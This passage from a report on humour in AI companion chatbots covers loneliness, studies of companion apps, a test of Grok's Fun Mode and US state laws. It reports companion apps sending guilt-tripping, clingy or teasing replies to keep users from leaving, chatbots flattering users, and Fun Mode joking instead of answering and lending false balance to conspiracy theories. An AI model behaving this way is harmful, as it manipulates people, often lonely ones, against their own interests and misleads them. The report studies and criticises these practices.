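One concern is that time spent with a companion system replaces time with friends. The best evidence that this matters is that ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Any effect of humour is speculative. A joking companion might compete with friends more directly than a plain one, since joking is much of what friends do together. It could also help a little, if a user repeats the robot's joke to a daughter on the phone.

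The strongest reply concerns people who have few alternatives. Most of those who gave up AI assistants presumably had somebody else to ask for help, and the student trial gave each participant a fellow student to text. An 85-year-old widower who can't leave his flat may have neither. His alternative to a robot is mostly television, and a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than YouTube did, at least over 15 minutes. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that companion systems can offer support and comfort, before turning to the harms.

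Officials who refuse people companion robots have to defend the results of that decision, just as the robots' designers have to defend theirs. An official who keeps the robots out of a housing scheme for fear of displacing human contact leaves the residents with whatever contact they have now, which may be very little.

This reply is convincing for the widower but much less so for a student with a dozen flatmates, and the same app serves both. The reply also holds only if people have as much human company available as before. If a council buys robots and then cuts volunteer visits, the robots have displaced human contact even though no resident chose them over a person.

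### A machine that isn't amused

When two friends laugh at the same thing, each learns that the other finds it funny too. An agent that writes "haha" gives the same signal but, as far as anyone can tell, isn't amused. On this argument, a lonely user who values the agent for finally sharing their sense of humour is mistaken. The same objection applies when the agent laughs at the user's own jokes. A chatbot that leans towards laughing, as Toplyn and Amir recommend, may end up flattering its user.

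However, users often know that they are talking to a program. People laugh at novels by long-dead authors without thinking they have been deceived. Some humour helps to prevent deception. When ElliQ jokes about being a robot, or an AI comedian describes sleep as defrag and reboot, the joke works only if the listener remembers that the speaker is a machine. Such jokes may remind users of this better than a legal notice does.

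Knowing that a companion is a program doesn't stop people from treating it as a person. In one experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, people chatted with Jessie, the companion from the loneliness trials, and knew it was an AI. When they said goodbye, Jessie sent some of them a clingy or intriguing reply. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after that reply, and 42.8 per cent of these people answered politely, including one who wrote, "You take care of yourself too."

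A disclosure notice addresses only part of the concern. It should prevent harm that comes from false beliefs about a chatbot or robot, but it is unlikely to stop lonely people from spending time and consideration on something that can't be hurt, because most of them already know what it is.

### Companies that earn more when people stay

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so longer use generally means more revenue. A firm could therefore have a financial reason to keep a user talking after the conversation no longer helps them.

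The clearest evidence comes from how apps respond when a user tries to leave. Researchers examined three sets of conversations and found that users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of them, a share that could exceed half in very long conversations. They then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people checked whether the app's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

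| App | Shows adverts | Sells extras | Manipulative replies, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 118 |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 114 |
| Replika | No | Yes | 62 |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 53 |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 27 |
| Flourish | No | No | 0 |

Across the first five apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative. Flourish, a well-being app run as a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, which suggests that a companion doesn't need these tactics.

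The table is weaker evidence about motives. Flourish is only one app, and Chai had the fewest manipulative replies of the other five even though it shows adverts. The researchers picked from popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Users write the characters on Character.ai, so some of the possessive replies may come from characters written to be possessive. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from how the models learned.

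Joking was not among the six tactics the researchers found. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, acted out physically holding the user back or ignored the goodbye. But the researchers sorted replies by the kind of pressure, not by tone, so some may have been playful, in the way that a host often says "You're leaving already?" to a guest half in jest.

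In the experiment with Jessie, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and got one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
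| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint led to more than 15 times as many messages, but only about 80 extra seconds of chat. People are almost obliged to ask when a chatbot says it has one more thing to tell them. The participants also hadn't chosen when to leave, because the website told them to say goodbye when their time was up. Someone who is late for bed might resist more, or might find it harder to resist because they have known the companion for a year. We can't learn much about lonely people in particular from either table, since the researchers recruited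 ordinary American adults.

People stayed because the hint made them curious or the more forceful replies made them angry enough to write back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint again raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

Firms could reply that everyone who sells entertainment wants the audience to stay, and that sitcoms end on cliffhangers for the same reason. The crudest tactics also risk driving users away, because begging, demanding and grabbing made people significantly more likely to say they would quit. But people were no more inclined to leave the app over the most effective tactic, the hint, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

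A joke could plausibly work the same way. It is cheerful and polite, and a user who has just laughed may not notice that it also made leaving awkward. Suppose a user tells the recipe chatbot they are off to bed and it replies, "And leave me alone with all this dough?" The line is a plea to stay, but anyone who objected to it would feel humourless. No experiment has tested a line like that, so its effect on whether users leave is an inference.

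The evidence that humour makes people less guarded is slightly better. The gift shop's humorous greeting made people say they were more willing to leave their email address, and viewers were less disgusted by racist and sexist jokes when a robot told them. Neither study involved lonely users.

The researchers' test for manipulation is whether people stay because they are enjoying themselves. This test also works badly for jokes, because a companion whose jokes keep someone up until three in the morning would not count as manipulative. Asking users the next day whether they were glad they stayed might be a better test.

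### A joke in place of an answer

The best example of a humorous setting that changed more than tone comes from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked six chatbots the same questions about nine conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks. They ran the tests in November 2024 and worded the questions as a casually curious person might. They tested one of the six, Grok-2 Mini, again with its "Fun Mode" switched on.

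Both versions of Grok tended to present conspiracy theories and established facts side by side, as if they were equally credible. The ordinary version often also countered the theories with facts and pointed to reliable sources. Fun Mode presented this false balance more consistently, very often played down how serious the claims were, and mostly avoided taking a position. It also often directed people to material that promoted the theories. To check the coding, two people coded the same answers, and they agreed closely on which ones showed false balance or played down the claims.

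When asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Fun Mode compared the idea to a science-fiction plot and added, "There's evidence of smoke, but where there's smoke, there could be fire". It joked instead of giving a definite answer, so a reader comes away thinking that the election might have been rigged. A serious chatbot can do much better. FitzGerald and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in particular conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for more than two months.

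The study is fairly good evidence of what Fun Mode did, because it compared two settings of one model on the same questions. It doesn't show what humour does in general, since the company described Fun Mode as "edgy" and its instructions may have told the model to be irreverent as well as funny. Fun Mode still refused to give false balance to the claim that Israel was involved in 9/11, so it kept some limits. X removed the Fun Mode button in December 2024, though users could still turn the mode on by typing a command, and newer models may behave differently. FitzGerald and colleagues call the jokes "spectacularly unfunny", but they didn't measure how funny the jokes were.

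Their study was not about loneliness, but the same evasion could be much worse when a user is confiding something. A companion that makes light of a question about an election might also make light of a message about not wanting to get up any more. Several findings suggest this could happen. The lively ChatGPT voice ignored signs of discomfort more often than the text version did, and the Hokkaido chatbot joked on purpose when users were unhappy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* also cites research in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or even harmful replies. None of this research shows a chatbot using a joke to deflect a real crisis, so the risk is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

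People also disclose things by joking about them. Someone who writes "nobody would notice if I vanished, lol" may be fooling around, or may be testing whether it is safe to say more. A companion chatbot instructed to be playful may well joke back. A friend who knew them would be more likely to tell the difference, but a lonely person may not have such a friend.

Jokes can hurt when they misfire, as people who met the aggressive chatbot or the self-mocking Sigma found. Lonely people may suffer more because they have fewer other conversations to offset a bad one, but this is an inference.

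### The law in December 2026

American states have started to regulate companion systems, mostly to prevent suicide and protect children. New York and California have laws in force, and Washington and Oregon have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Idaho and Nebraska have also enacted companion laws.

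The first four states all require operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services, but they differ on much of the rest. The official texts are the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). New York's notice rule is in a separate section, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) reproduces.

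| State | Notice that the companion isn't human | Rules on keeping users engaged |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Everyone, at the start and at least every three hours | None |
| California | Anyone it might otherwise mislead, and all known minors | Known minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours |
| Washington | Everyone, at the start and every three hours (minors every hour) | For minors, operators must take measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" |
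| Oregon | Anyone it might otherwise mislead, and all minors | For minors, break reminders every three hours, and measures against time-maximising rewards and guilt at goodbyes |

An analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier draft of SB 243 that would have prohibited reward systems that foster addictive engagement. The final law has no such ban, but it lets people injured by a breach sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes the Oregon and Washington laws as a next generation of chatbot laws because they cover engagement and design.

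Neither law mentions humour, but some of their rules would apply to jokes. Washington's list of eight manipulative techniques includes simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation. The list makes no exception for joking, so the recipe chatbot's line about being left alone with the dough could be a problem if the chatbot were a companion and its user were 15. The list also includes excessive praise that aims to foster attachment, which might cover a companion that laughs too hard at a child's every joke. Whatever the user's age, Washington operators must also take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human. A sarcastic "Of course I'm human, I cried at *Titanic*" would conflict with the notice on the same screen, even if the user understood the joke.

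Oregon's ban on rewards requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a companion from giving minors rewards or affirmations, on a variable schedule or otherwise, to maximise the time they spend with it. Jokes told at unpredictable moments could fit that description, and unpredictability is part of what makes jokes funny. Whether they broke the law would presumably depend on the operator's purpose, which is hard to prove without written evidence from inside the company.

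The definitions also leave gaps. Oregon counts a system as a companion only if it remembers users, asks unprompted questions on emotional topics and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, so the law wouldn't cover one that did the other two but waited for users to speak first. Oregon also exempts stand-alone speakers and voice-activated assistants, which might include a robot like ElliQ. California exempts these devices only if they don't sustain a relationship or provoke emotional responses, so a robot that remembers its owner's life would probably not be exempt there.

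California's newest law, SB 1119, covers minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT. The law sets time limits and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. Operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the law. An outline of the bill that the California State Senate published before the vote also included yearly risk assessments and measures against isolation and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them).

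The limits on engagement in these laws protect minors. A lonely 80-year-old man in New York will read every three hours that his companion isn't human, but the companion law doesn't stop it from begging him not to go. General consumer law might prevent this. Researchers who studied chatbot farewells argue that such tactics fit the US Federal Trade Commission's account of dark patterns, designs that undermine people's ability to choose freely, and the EU AI Act's wording on manipulation, but a regulator or court would have to agree.

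### Safeguards for jokes

Designers can reduce the risks of humour without giving it up. The most obvious rule is that a companion shouldn't joke when a user seems distressed, which is nearly the opposite of the Hokkaido rule. The rule would cost very little. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 messages come from someone in distress, and that a detector catches 18 of them but also flags 98 harmless ones by mistake. If the companion normally jokes in one reply out of ten, switching the jokes off for all flagged messages means

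98 × 0.1 ≈ 10 harmless jokes lost

18 × 0.1 ≈ 2 badly timed jokes avoided

That is worth doing if the harm from a joke to someone in distress is more than about five and a half times the good from an ordinary joke, which seems very likely. The detector still misses two distressed messages. Turning jokes off for the rest of the conversation, not just for one reply, would help with those, because an upset person usually sends more than one message.

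A reasonable objection to this rule is that some people cope by joking, and a companion that turns solemn whenever they mention their troubles may make them feel like patients. A companion could let the user bring the humour back. If someone has been talking about a funeral and then jokes about the sandwiches, it can respond warmly, but it shouldn't be the first to joke about the funeral. If the user's joke might itself be a disclosure, like the one about vanishing, the companion should reply to what it could mean before playing along.

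Other safeguards follow from the evidence on farewells and Fun Mode:

- A companion should let people go. Any joke after a goodbye should need no answer, so it can't ask a question, hint at more to come or pretend to be hurt.
- Jokes should come after the answer and never replace it, especially on health, money or politics.
- Developers should repeat their safety tests for every humour setting, because a model that handles conspiracy questions acceptably in its ordinary mode may not do so in a funny one.
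- Teasing the user should be off unless the user turns it on, and the user should be able to turn all jokes off.
- Crisis messages and notices that the companion isn't human should be free of jokes.

If a companion learns which jokes to keep from the length of conversations, it will favour whatever jokes make people stay, including ones that make them feel bad about leaving. Learning from laughter is better, though polite laughter would still mislead it. Developers could also ask users now and then whether they would like more jokes, fewer or different ones, which would produce less data but record what users want.
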